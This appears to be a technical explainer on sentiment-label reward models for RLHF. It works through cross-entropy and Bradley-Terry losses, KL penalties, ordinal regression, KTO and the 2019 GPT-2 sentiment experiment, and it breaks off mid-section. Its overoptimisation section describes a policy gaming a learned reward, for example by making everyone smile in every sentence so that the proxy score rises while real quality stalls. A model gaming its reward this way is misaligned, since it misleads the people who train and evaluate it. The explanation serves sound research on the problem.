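# Reward models trained on human sentiment labels: what they learn from positive and negative examples, and where they fail

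## Background: sentiment labels, reward models and training on a learned score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on human judgements of text so that the number predicts how people would judge text they have not seen. They then use this number in place of human judgements to train a second network, a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known through ChatGPT.

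One of the simplest kinds of reward model is trained on sentiment labels. A sentiment label is a person's judgement of how positive or negative a text is, or a reaction that expresses approval or disapproval of it.

### Continuing a text, and learning from reward

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the text starts as "The color of the sky", the first step adds "is" and the second adds "blue". The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

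Developers first train such a model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, only to predict the next token. The result is a very good autocomplete. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. This first training favours a useful continuation over a rambling one, or a cheerful one over a bleak one, only if that kind occurs more often in the training text.

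Reinforcement learning changes those odds using rewards. The model being trained, called the policy, generates a continuation, which receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make continuations with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation in the field's standard terms: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the new state is the old text with the token appended. These are all known exactly, but the reward is missing because a paragraph of fiction, unlike a game of Go, has no winner. A formula that counts happy words would be easy to write, but a policy trained on it would probably end up stringing happy words together.

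### The chain from label to policy

People can judge the mood of a paragraph in a few seconds, but training a language model can require millions of such judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the OpenAI work that brought RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million generated texts. At ten seconds per text, one person would need more than 5,500 hours to score them, or nearly three years of full-time work, and training would have to wait for the scores. For the sentiment task, 5,000 human judgements were enough to train a reward model, which scored the 2 million texts.

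The work goes in four steps:

1. **Collect labels.** The original language model generates continuations of many prompts, and people judge them.
2. **Fit the reward model.** Developers take a copy of the language model, give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and train it until the number predicts the labels. The exact loss function depends on the kind of label.
3. **Train the policy.** Another copy of the language model generates continuations, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm updates the copy. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which is the language model it started from.
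4. **Check with people.** Labelers compare texts from the trained policy with texts from the reference model or from a rival.

The last step matters because step 3 trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that the policy has improved. Researchers call this score the proxy reward. They check it against a trusted standard, the gold reward, which comes from people or, in some experiments, a large model standing in for people. Ziegler and colleagues warned that even human evaluation is limited when the same workers also supplied the training labels. A good result then shows that the policy has fitted those workers' judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

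### Three kinds of sentiment label

An absolute label rates one text on its own. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used collection of sentences from film reviews, crowdworkers marked how positive or negative each sentence was. "The plot never recovers from its first ten minutes" is negative regardless of the other sentences. Product reviews marked positive or negative also have absolute labels. A classifier trained on such labels outputs the probability p that a text is positive, which it calculates from the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A p of 0.5 corresponds to log odds of 0, and a p of 0.9 to about 2.2. Log odds can serve as a reward, and because they have no upper limit, a more positive text can always score higher.

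In a comparison, a labeler picks the best of two or more texts by some standard. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and told them to "choose the most positive and happy continuation". If the excerpt ends with nervous visitors at a police counter, a continuation in which the constable smiles and waves them in should beat one in which the constable asks what they want. Labelers were to weigh the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. They were also to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if it was cheerful, so their choices also reflected a rule unrelated to happiness.

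A comparison ranks texts but doesn't record how positive each one is, so if all four continuations are gloomy, the least gloomy one wins. Lambert makes the same point about chatbots in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, where he notes that a model can still learn something from the label when every answer is wrong. To get scores from comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring text A to text B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73%.

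The third kind of label comes from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses the hearts that people leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. A user presses and holds on a reply and picks the heart; roughly one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers counted a heart as 1 and no heart as 0. They argue for using such data because paid annotators follow a rulebook that may not match what ordinary users care about.

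A heart is an absolute label because it applies to a single reply, but it records how the reader felt about the text, while the film-review label and the choice of the happiest continuation both judge the text's mood. Someone who asks for a funeral poem may love a very sad one, and someone whose program keeps crashing may be irritated by a cheerful reply. In practice, the text's mood and the reader's reaction overlap more than these cases suggest. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding", often as a warm way to end a chat. They warn that a reward model trained on hearts mainly captures positive tone.

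Label noise also means something slightly different for user reactions. For a paid labeler, noise is any label that differs from what a careful judge with the same instructions would give. Users have no instructions, so it's hard to say which of their missing hearts are errors. When 999 messages in 1,000 go without a heart, most of those must come from people who were satisfied enough, were busy, or had never noticed the feature.

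### KL divergence

The penalty in step 3 usually measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each text the policy generates has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over many generated texts, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and it is measured in nats.

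Suppose that after "The constable looked up and" the reference model gives "smiled" and "frowned" a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Two identical distributions give 0. Over a longer text the contributions add up, so 24 choices that each shift by this much come to about 8.8 nats. That is close to a real setting: Ziegler and colleagues generated continuations of 24 tokens and aimed for 10 nats in the sentiment task. Ten sounds small. But it is the average of a logarithm, and e to the power of 10 is about 22,000, so a typical continuation from such a policy is some 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. (KL is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two models changes the answer. In the example it would be 0.51.)

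The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's score is meaningful. In the 2019 sentiment task, the researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting is a fault of the reward model: it fits its training labels, including their errors, better than it predicts new ones. This can happen when a large network trained on a few thousand labels memorises individual cases. A reward model that agrees with 95% of its training comparisons but 65% of new ones has overfitted badly. Developers can detect this before a policy exists by testing the reward model on labels held back from training. Ziegler and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting by training on each label only once.

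Overoptimisation appears in the policy when the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert links this to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

Overoptimisation can happen without overfitting, though overfitting makes it worse. For example, a reward model may have correctly learned that labelers tend to choose continuations in which somebody smiles. It could predict held-back labels very well, because ordinary continuations contain one smile or none. But a policy trained hard against its score may produce paragraphs where everyone smiles in every sentence. No labeler saw a text like that, so the high score for it is extrapolation. Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from an unchanged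 language model and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same weakness. As n grows, the chosen response is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. That seems about right for a long training run with a small KL penalty, but it may be an overstatement for a short run with a large one.

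### Why sentiment was an early test case

Two years before the OpenAI experiment, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. This one was trained only to predict the next character, without any sentiment labels. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

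The researchers then froze the network and used its internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers or "units", to represent the text it had just read. They trained a simple linear classifier on these representations, using labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match an established neural classifier and 232 to match the 30-model combination, both of which had trained on 6,920.

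The classifier needed so few labelled examples because it relied on a handful of units, one of which held almost all the sentiment information. Using a cut-off on that unit alone, Radford and colleagues sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, most of the resulting reviews had the matching sentiment. Such a unit plausibly forms because tone is useful for prediction, since a reviewer who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining.

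Eleven labels can be enough to identify which of a network's existing features represents sentiment, but they are too few for the network to learn sentiment from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to this result as a possible reason their style tasks needed so little data, and it fits their decision to build the reward model from a pretrained language model.

In the same experiments, accuracy on Yelp reviews of local businesses levelled off after about ten labels. With the full set of 598,000 examples it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used short word sequences. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the training text, because Amazon reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere. Current language models are trained on much broader text, so these figures are out of date, but a few labels are still enough for high accuracy only when the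 network already represents what the labels describe.

### Human labels in 2026

Reward models trained on human labels are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers often check the answer or run the tests instead of using a reward model. Lambert noted in March 2026 that AI models now provide much of the feedback that used to come from people comparing responses. Cost is one reason. He puts a small contract for human comparisons at around $500,000. Another source is the rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Judging the mood of a paragraph is one such task. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided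 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human preferences, although they object that a single number comes without reasons. It is not public how much of the data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

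## From labels to a score: how the reward model is trained

### A language model with a new last layer

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 774 million parameters. At each position in a text, its 36 layers compute a list of 1,280 numbers, called an embedding, which represents the text up to that position. The language model's output layer turns this list into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. The researchers replaced that layer with one that multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds the results into a single number.

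The network computes an embedding for every token, but only the last one covers the whole text. Developers therefore usually compute the reward from the final token's embedding, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

The new layer's weights start out random, so the scores are meaningless until training adjusts those weights along with the rest of the network. Ziegler and colleagues processed their labels eight at a time, so one pass through 5,000 comparisons gave 625 updates. That is very little training for a network of this size, but it can be enough because a pretrained network may already represent mood, as the sentiment unit showed.

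The size and direction of each update depend on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Absolute labels and comparisons need different losses.

### Absolute labels: cross-entropy and log odds

Suppose labelers have marked each text as positive or negative. The network outputs a score s, and the logistic function, written σ, converts it into a probability p that the text is positive:

p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

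Solving for s gives ln(p/(1−p)), so the score is the log odds. The usual loss for these labels is binary cross-entropy:

- loss = −ln(p) if the label is positive
- loss = −ln(1−p) if the label is negative

A score of 2 gives p = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the labeler marked the text as positive and 2.13 if the labeler marked it as negative. The slope of the loss is p − 1 for a positive label and p for a negative one. At this score the slopes are −0.12 and 0.88, so training raises the score slightly if the label is positive and lowers it much more if the label is negative.

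Ziegler and colleagues used log odds as the reward in a controlled test without human labelers. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews, half of them positive, and used its score to reward continuations of book excerpts. A score of +4 means a 98.2% probability of "positive", and a score of +8 means 99.97%.

Log odds measure the classifier's confidence that a text is positive, not how positive the text is. "I liked it, and so did my wife" is mild praise, but hardly anyone would call it negative, so it could score +8. "I sobbed through the last hour and I'd give anything to see it again" is much stronger praise, but it might score only +3 because sobbing also appears in unhappy reviews. Reinforcement learning treats these scores as amounts of reward, so a policy would get a higher reward for the milder sentence.

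The scale also distorts how much reward the policy gains from an improvement. Moving a text's score from −2 to +2 raises its predicted probability of being positive from 12% to 88% and adds 4 to the reward. Moving the score from +2 to +8 raises the probability by only another 12 percentage points but adds 6. The policy thus gains more by making a cheerful text even more clearly positive than by turning a gloomy text into a cheerful one.

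Certainty that a text is positive rises with how positive it is when labelers have different thresholds for calling a text positive. If 60% of labelers call a pleasant paragraph positive and 95% call a joyful one positive, the correct log odds are 0.4 and 2.9, so the joyful paragraph correctly scores higher. But if all labelers mark both a happy text and an ecstatic one as positive, the two have identical labels, and any difference between their scores comes from something other than the labelers' view of intensity.

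How much the spacing between scores matters depends on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put texts in the right order, a property the paper calls order consistency. That is enough for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring text regardless of its lead. But the size of the differences matters when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, because training weighs each gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Stretching the top of the scale increases the gains there, so training favors moving the policy further.

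### When positive labels are rare

Some absolute labels are very unbalanced. Only about 0.1% of chatbot replies received a heart, so a random sample of a million replies would contain only about 1,000 hearts. To compensate, Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% of their million training examples.

Rebalancing raises every reply's log odds by about 4.7. The odds that a reply has a heart equal the overall ratio of hearted to other replies, multiplied by how many times as common replies like it are among the hearted ones as among the rest. Rebalancing changes only the overall ratio, from 0.001/0.999 to 0.1/0.9. That makes the odds 111 times as large, and ln(111) is about 4.7.

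Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. If the reward is the log odds, it doesn't change the best policy either, because every possible reply gains equally. But the probabilities need correcting, because a reply that the rebalanced model gives a 50% chance of a heart has a real chance of about 0.9%.

The shift is exactly 4.7 only if the classifier fits its data perfectly and the developers pick the extra hearts at random. If they took more hearts from one kind of conversation, scores for that kind would rise more than other scores.

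### Comparisons: the Bradley-Terry loss

A comparison gives neither text a label of its own, so the loss has to use both scores together. It does so through the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a text's score. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives this formula by giving each text a hidden strength, e raised to its score, and dividing A's strength by the sum of the two. The loss is

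loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen text scores one point higher than the rejected text, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen text scores one point lower. This is binary cross-entropy again, applied to the difference between two scores instead of a single score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls reward-model training "logistic regression on reward differences".

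Sun and colleagues state the assumptions about labelers that make this formula correct. They assume that each text has a fixed true value, and that each labeler adds a personal bias to the value of each text and picks the text with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model. The logistic version is convenient and fits well enough, but nothing about sentiment requires it.

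A reward model has to learn usable scores even though each text typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, sports statisticians use Bradley-Terry to rate teams that play many matches. A chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues discuss ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. Fitting a separate rating for each text would not work from one comparison each, and it would give no score to texts that nobody has compared. The reward model instead computes the score from the text's embedding. When a text about a smiling constable beats one about a bored constable, the update also raises the scores of other texts with embeddings similar to the winner's.

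Although the labels come in pairs, the finished network can score one text at a time, which is useful for reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of character chatbots in production. Its developers trained one Bradley-Terry model that scores each response separately and another that reads two responses together and picks the better one. They used both to evaluate chatbots, but only the separate scores to guide reinforcement learning.

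### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to choose the best of four continuations, so that the time spent reading the prompt would yield more information. Their loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

loss = −ln( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)) )

Here r_0 to r_3 are the four scores, and r_b is the score of the continuation the labeler chose. The fraction, known as a softmax, is the probability the reward model gives to that choice. (The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, minimising it would teach the network to give the chosen text the lowest score.)

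Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the labeler picks the first continuation. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. The probability of the choice is 7.39/12.11 = 0.61, and the loss is −ln(0.61) = 0.49. If the labeler had picked the continuation with a score of 1, the probability would have been 0.22 and the loss 1.49. An untrained model that scores all four equally has a loss of ln(4), or 1.39.

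The slopes show how a single label changes the scores. When the labeler chooses the first continuation, training pushes its score up by 0.39, which is 1 minus its probability, and pushes the other three down by their own probabilities of 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The most probable of those three gets the largest push down, even though the labeler may have thought it nearly as happy as the winner. The label records only that the labeler preferred the winner to the other three, not how the labeler would rank those three.

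### Why the scores have no natural zero

The pushes in that example add up to zero, apart from rounding, because a comparison loss depends only on the differences between scores. If all four scores rise by 100, to 102, 101, 100 and 100, every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels out of the fraction, and the loss is still 0.49.

The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. Labelers only compare continuations of the same excerpt, so the reward model could add 5 to the score of every continuation of a wedding scene, subtract 5 from every continuation of a funeral scene, and fit the labels equally well. So a score of 3 for a wedding continuation and 1 for a funeral continuation don't establish which text is happier. Absolute labels, by contrast, provide a common reference, because log odds of zero mark the line between positive and negative for every prompt.

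In theory, this freedom doesn't harm the policy. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy under a KL penalty. The policy only chooses among continuations of the prompt it is given, and the added term shifts all their rewards by the same amount.

In practice, the reward's overall level and scale still need to be set. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's continuations. For example, if the raw scores had a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4, a score of 20 would become 1.5.

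The mean mattered in their set-up because they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. With normalised scores, −1 is clearly worse than average. If ordinary continuations had scored around −14, the same −1 would have strongly rewarded leaving out the full stop.

The variance matters because training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. Keeping the variance at 1 gives a particular penalty a similar strength each time the researchers retrain the reward model. However, normalised scores no longer translate directly into probabilities. In the example above, a lead of one normalised point equals four raw points, so it corresponds to a 98% chance of winning, compared with 73% for a lead of one raw point.

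Normalising with a single mean does not remove the offsets between prompts. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, and find no theoretical reason to avoid it. This would be natural for sentiment, since people can say which of two unrelated paragraphs is happier. But many of those labels would mostly reflect the excerpts used as prompts, such as whether a scene starts at a wedding or a funeral, which the policy does not control.

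### Ties and intensity

Each kind of label leaves out something that a labeler might have noticed:

| Label | Common reference across prompts | Ties | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Yes, the line between the two | Texts can share a label, even if they differ a lot | No |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Yes, if labelers use the scale alike | Yes | Yes |
| Best of two or four | No | Only with an extra "tie" option | No |
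| Graded comparison | No | Yes, if the scale has a midpoint | Yes, for the gap between two texts |

Ratings look best in the table, and an early version of Ziegler and colleagues' experiment asked labelers for a score from 1 to 10. Even good labelers used the scale differently, so the researchers had to normalise the ratings. Many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy's texts. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers, so the researchers switched to comparisons.

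In a graded comparison, labelers say which text is better and by how much. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. He says developers often reduce the answers to "A is better than B" before training, which discards how much better A was.

*RLBFF* (2025) turns graded judgements of helpfulness into yes-or-no labels. A response gets a "yes" if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and a "no" if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful. A sentiment version would keep only texts that all annotators found clearly happy or clearly unhappy. This would give cleaner labels but remove the mild cases from which the model could learn degrees of happiness.

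### Using graded comparisons properly

Developers who want to keep the strength of each preference have mostly modified the Bradley-Terry loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such changes. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score difference, so a "significantly better" response had to score 3 points above the rejected one to get the same loss as a "negligibly better" response with a tied score. Another method multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. The third treats the label as a split vote, for example 95% to 5% for a strong preference and 65% to 35% for a weak one. Developers have to choose all of these numbers by guesswork.

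Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method, to learn the boundaries between grades during training. For a seven-point scale, six thresholds divide the possible score differences into seven segments, and the middle segment stands for a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the probability that the labeler's grade falls below a threshold t is σ(t − d). The probability of a particular grade is σ(t − d) at its upper threshold minus σ(t − d) at its lower one.

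Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±2 and ±4, and text A leads text B by 3 points. The model gives "A is better" a probability of σ(4−3) − σ(2−3) = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. It gives 27% to "A is much better", 19% to "A is slightly better", 5% to a tie and 3% to all the grades favouring B combined. If the labeler answers "A is better", the loss is −ln(0.46), or 0.77. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together, with a penalty on large thresholds. Without the penalty, a model that had placed every training example in the right segment could keep reducing its loss indefinitely by scaling up the scores and thresholds.

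The researchers trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of graded comparisons of chatbot responses. A version of their method with symmetrical thresholds did modestly better than the three patches and two other variants of the method, getting the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training set and benchmark. On 448 test comparisons, this version predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. The patched models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at best 16% and 49%.

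On one benchmark, the method also misranked fewer pairs than a plain Bradley-Terry model, 282 instead of 433. The average lead of the wrong response in the misranked pairs fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. Part of that drop may only reflect smaller scores overall, because the penalty on the thresholds also tends to shrink the scores, so the number of errors is the more reliable comparison. None of these labels concerned sentiment, but "much happier" and "slightly happier" would fit the same formula.

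### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: good and bad labels without a reward model

One can also train the policy directly on labels. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of chosen and rejected texts and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy. It replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a constant β. Training raises this ratio for chosen texts relative to rejected ones.

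Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, needs only texts with a good or bad label. Its name comes from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With r as the log ratio, the loss is

- loss = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a text labelled good
- loss = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for a text labelled bad

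The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, respectively. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing it exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero.

Suppose β is 0.1, z is 1, and training has made a text about 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model, so that r is 5. Then σ(β(r − z)) is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. With both weights at 1, the loss is 0.40 if the text is good and 0.60 if it is bad. The policy can't lower its loss simply by raising the probability of cheerful sentences after every prompt, because the reference point z would rise as well.

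KTO and cross-entropy treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose the model gives a score of −8 to a text with a positive label. Under cross-entropy, the size of the slope is almost 1, which is the maximum. In KTO, if β(r − z) is −8, the slope of σ is 0.0003, so the example has practically no effect. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means the model learns very little from correct labels on unusual texts. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can underfit for this reason.

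When one label is much more common than the other, KTO adjusts the weights on good examples (λ_D) and bad examples (λ_U). The recommended setting makes λ_D times the number of good examples 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. If users heart one message in a thousand, λ_D would have to be about 1,000 to 1,500 times λ_U, which is far outside the tested range and would give each heart an enormous influence on training. This would also count every message without a heart as a bad example, and most of them aren't.

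Prospect theory is best known for the finding that losses hurt more than equal gains please. But KTO sets both weights to 1 by default, so it doesn't include this asymmetry unless a developer adds it.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since adapted KTO to diffusion language models, a different family of text generators. All such methods produce no separate reward model. Sun and colleagues point out that this drawback makes it hard or impossible to choose among several responses at the time of use, as best-of-n sampling does.

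### How absolute labels perform against comparisons

Separate good and bad examples can work as well as comparisons, even though a comparison shows directly which of two texts people like more. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, discarding the record of which texts were paired. KTO, trained on these separate examples, still matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, switching one model from DPO to KTO raised its accuracy from 40% to 53.5%.

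They then checked whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs. When they removed 90% of the good examples, leaving most bad ones without a partner, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt. The KTO model's responses beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, even though KTO had 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the result is better read as a tie, though still an impressive one given how much less data KTO had.

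These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because KTO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its labels. A method that ignores surprising examples may do well on noisy public datasets whatever form the labels take. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when comparisons are consistent and contain little noise.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the two more cleanly in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They use the same numerical rewards to train one model to predict each reward and another to predict the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Predicting differences has an advantage when something about the prompt affects all its labels equally. For example, if a strict labeler marks down every continuation of one excerpt by the same amount, the strictness cancels out. Predicting each reward has an advantage when the responses to a prompt are nearly all alike.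 If a model continues a funeral scene with ten gloomy paragraphs, comparing them reveals little about happiness, but a reward model trained on absolute labels can still learn from the contrast with cheerful paragraphs written for other prompts.

A simulation supported this. Without any prompt-wide disturbance, predicting the rewards themselves worked better than predicting differences in every run where both kinds of response occurred. As the disturbance grew, predicting differences came to work better.

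Lee and colleagues also tested real text, using 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each and labels from three existing reward models. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, the model trained on differences picked better responses, whichever reward model had supplied the labels. With 512, its shortfall from the best available response was 10% to 24% smaller. The researchers conclude that the better choice depends on the number of labels per prompt.

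Their theory covers numerical rewards and squared errors, so it may not carry over exactly to thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels or to a choice of the happiest continuation, but it is a reason for caution about the usual preference for comparisons. The labelers in the 2019 sentiment task saw four continuations per excerpt, far fewer than 64. With so few, the main argument for comparisons is probably the practical one that Ziegler and colleagues gave, that people find it easier to pick the happiest text than to use a scale consistently.

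## The 2019 experiment: steering a language model with 5,000 comparisons

Before 2019, researchers had used human comparisons mainly to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know whether comparisons could also change how a large language model writes. They began with two styles, happy and vividly descriptive. Many later sentiment experiments have reused parts of their design.

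### The task and the labels

The researchers trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so that it would write fiction. For each question, they picked an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens that started and ended at a full stop, and the model wrote four continuations of 24 tokens. The researchers kept only continuations with a full stop near the end and cut each one off at that full stop, so labelers mostly read complete sentences.

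Workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, chose the happiest of the four continuations. Their written instructions, including the rule against sexually explicit or offensive text, were a few lines long. The researchers conveyed the rest through about 50 example comparisons they had labelled themselves, so the written instructions don't fully define the standard. The labels used to train the reward model also don't record whether a losing continuation was too gloomy or too crude.

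The 5,000 labels cover only about 4,200 distinct questions, because one question in every twenty went to five different labelers to measure how often they agreed. The count leaves out the test questions that Scale used to screen workers and the answers of workers it rejected. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short project this screening can easily cost more than the labels.

### Training the policy

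The policy wrote its 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024. Its reward for a continuation y of an excerpt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities of the continuation under the policy and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a continuation scores 1.5 and is 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so with a β of 0.05 the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.0.

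Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy after each batch and limited how much a single batch could change it.

With a fixed β, different training runs sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the policies hard to compare. The researchers therefore set a target of 10 nats for sentiment and adjusted β during training. If the KL divergence was 11 nats, 10% above the target, β rose by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rose by 2%, the largest change allowed in one step. Fifty 2% increases in a row would multiply β by 2.7.

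### What the labelers preferred

The final test used 1,024 new excerpts. For each excerpt, three labelers each picked the best of four continuations, two from each of two models, shown in random order. The model with the most votes won the excerpt. The table gives the share of excerpts that the policy with 5,000 labels won and lost.

| Opponent | Happiness | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88–12 | 86–14 |
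| Policy trained on a review classifier | 77–23 | Not tested |
| Policy with 20,000 labels | 48–52 | 47–53 |
| Policy with 5,000 labels collected during training | 50–50 | 48–52 |

The paper's introduction gives a single win rate of 86% over the untrained model for the two tasks. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports 88% for sentiment and 86% for description, so the introduction probably quotes the description result.

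Majority voting makes these victories look larger than single votes would. If every labeler independently chose the trained policy 78% of the time, it would win about 88% of the majority votes. Assuming independence is a simplification, since some excerpts must have been easier than others, but an individual labeler's preference could well have been closer to 80% than 90%, which is still a big effect for so few labels.

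One excerpt ends with a woman called Ailia rising to face a man called Gunnar. In the untrained model's continuation, somebody refuses to fight and Gunnar insists. In the trained policy's continuation, Gunnar smiles at Ailia and waits for her to smile back. Smiles appear in seven of the nine sentiment samples the paper prints from the trained policy, and in none of the nine from the untrained model.

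### More labels, and labels collected during training

Labelers could not detect a difference between the models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels. The 48–52 result is within the margin of error, which is about 3 points from the random choice of 1,024 excerpts alone. The paper is less clear about smaller sets. According to its results section, quality starts to drop at 5,000 labels as the set shrinks, but its conclusion counts 2,500 as enough for sentiment.

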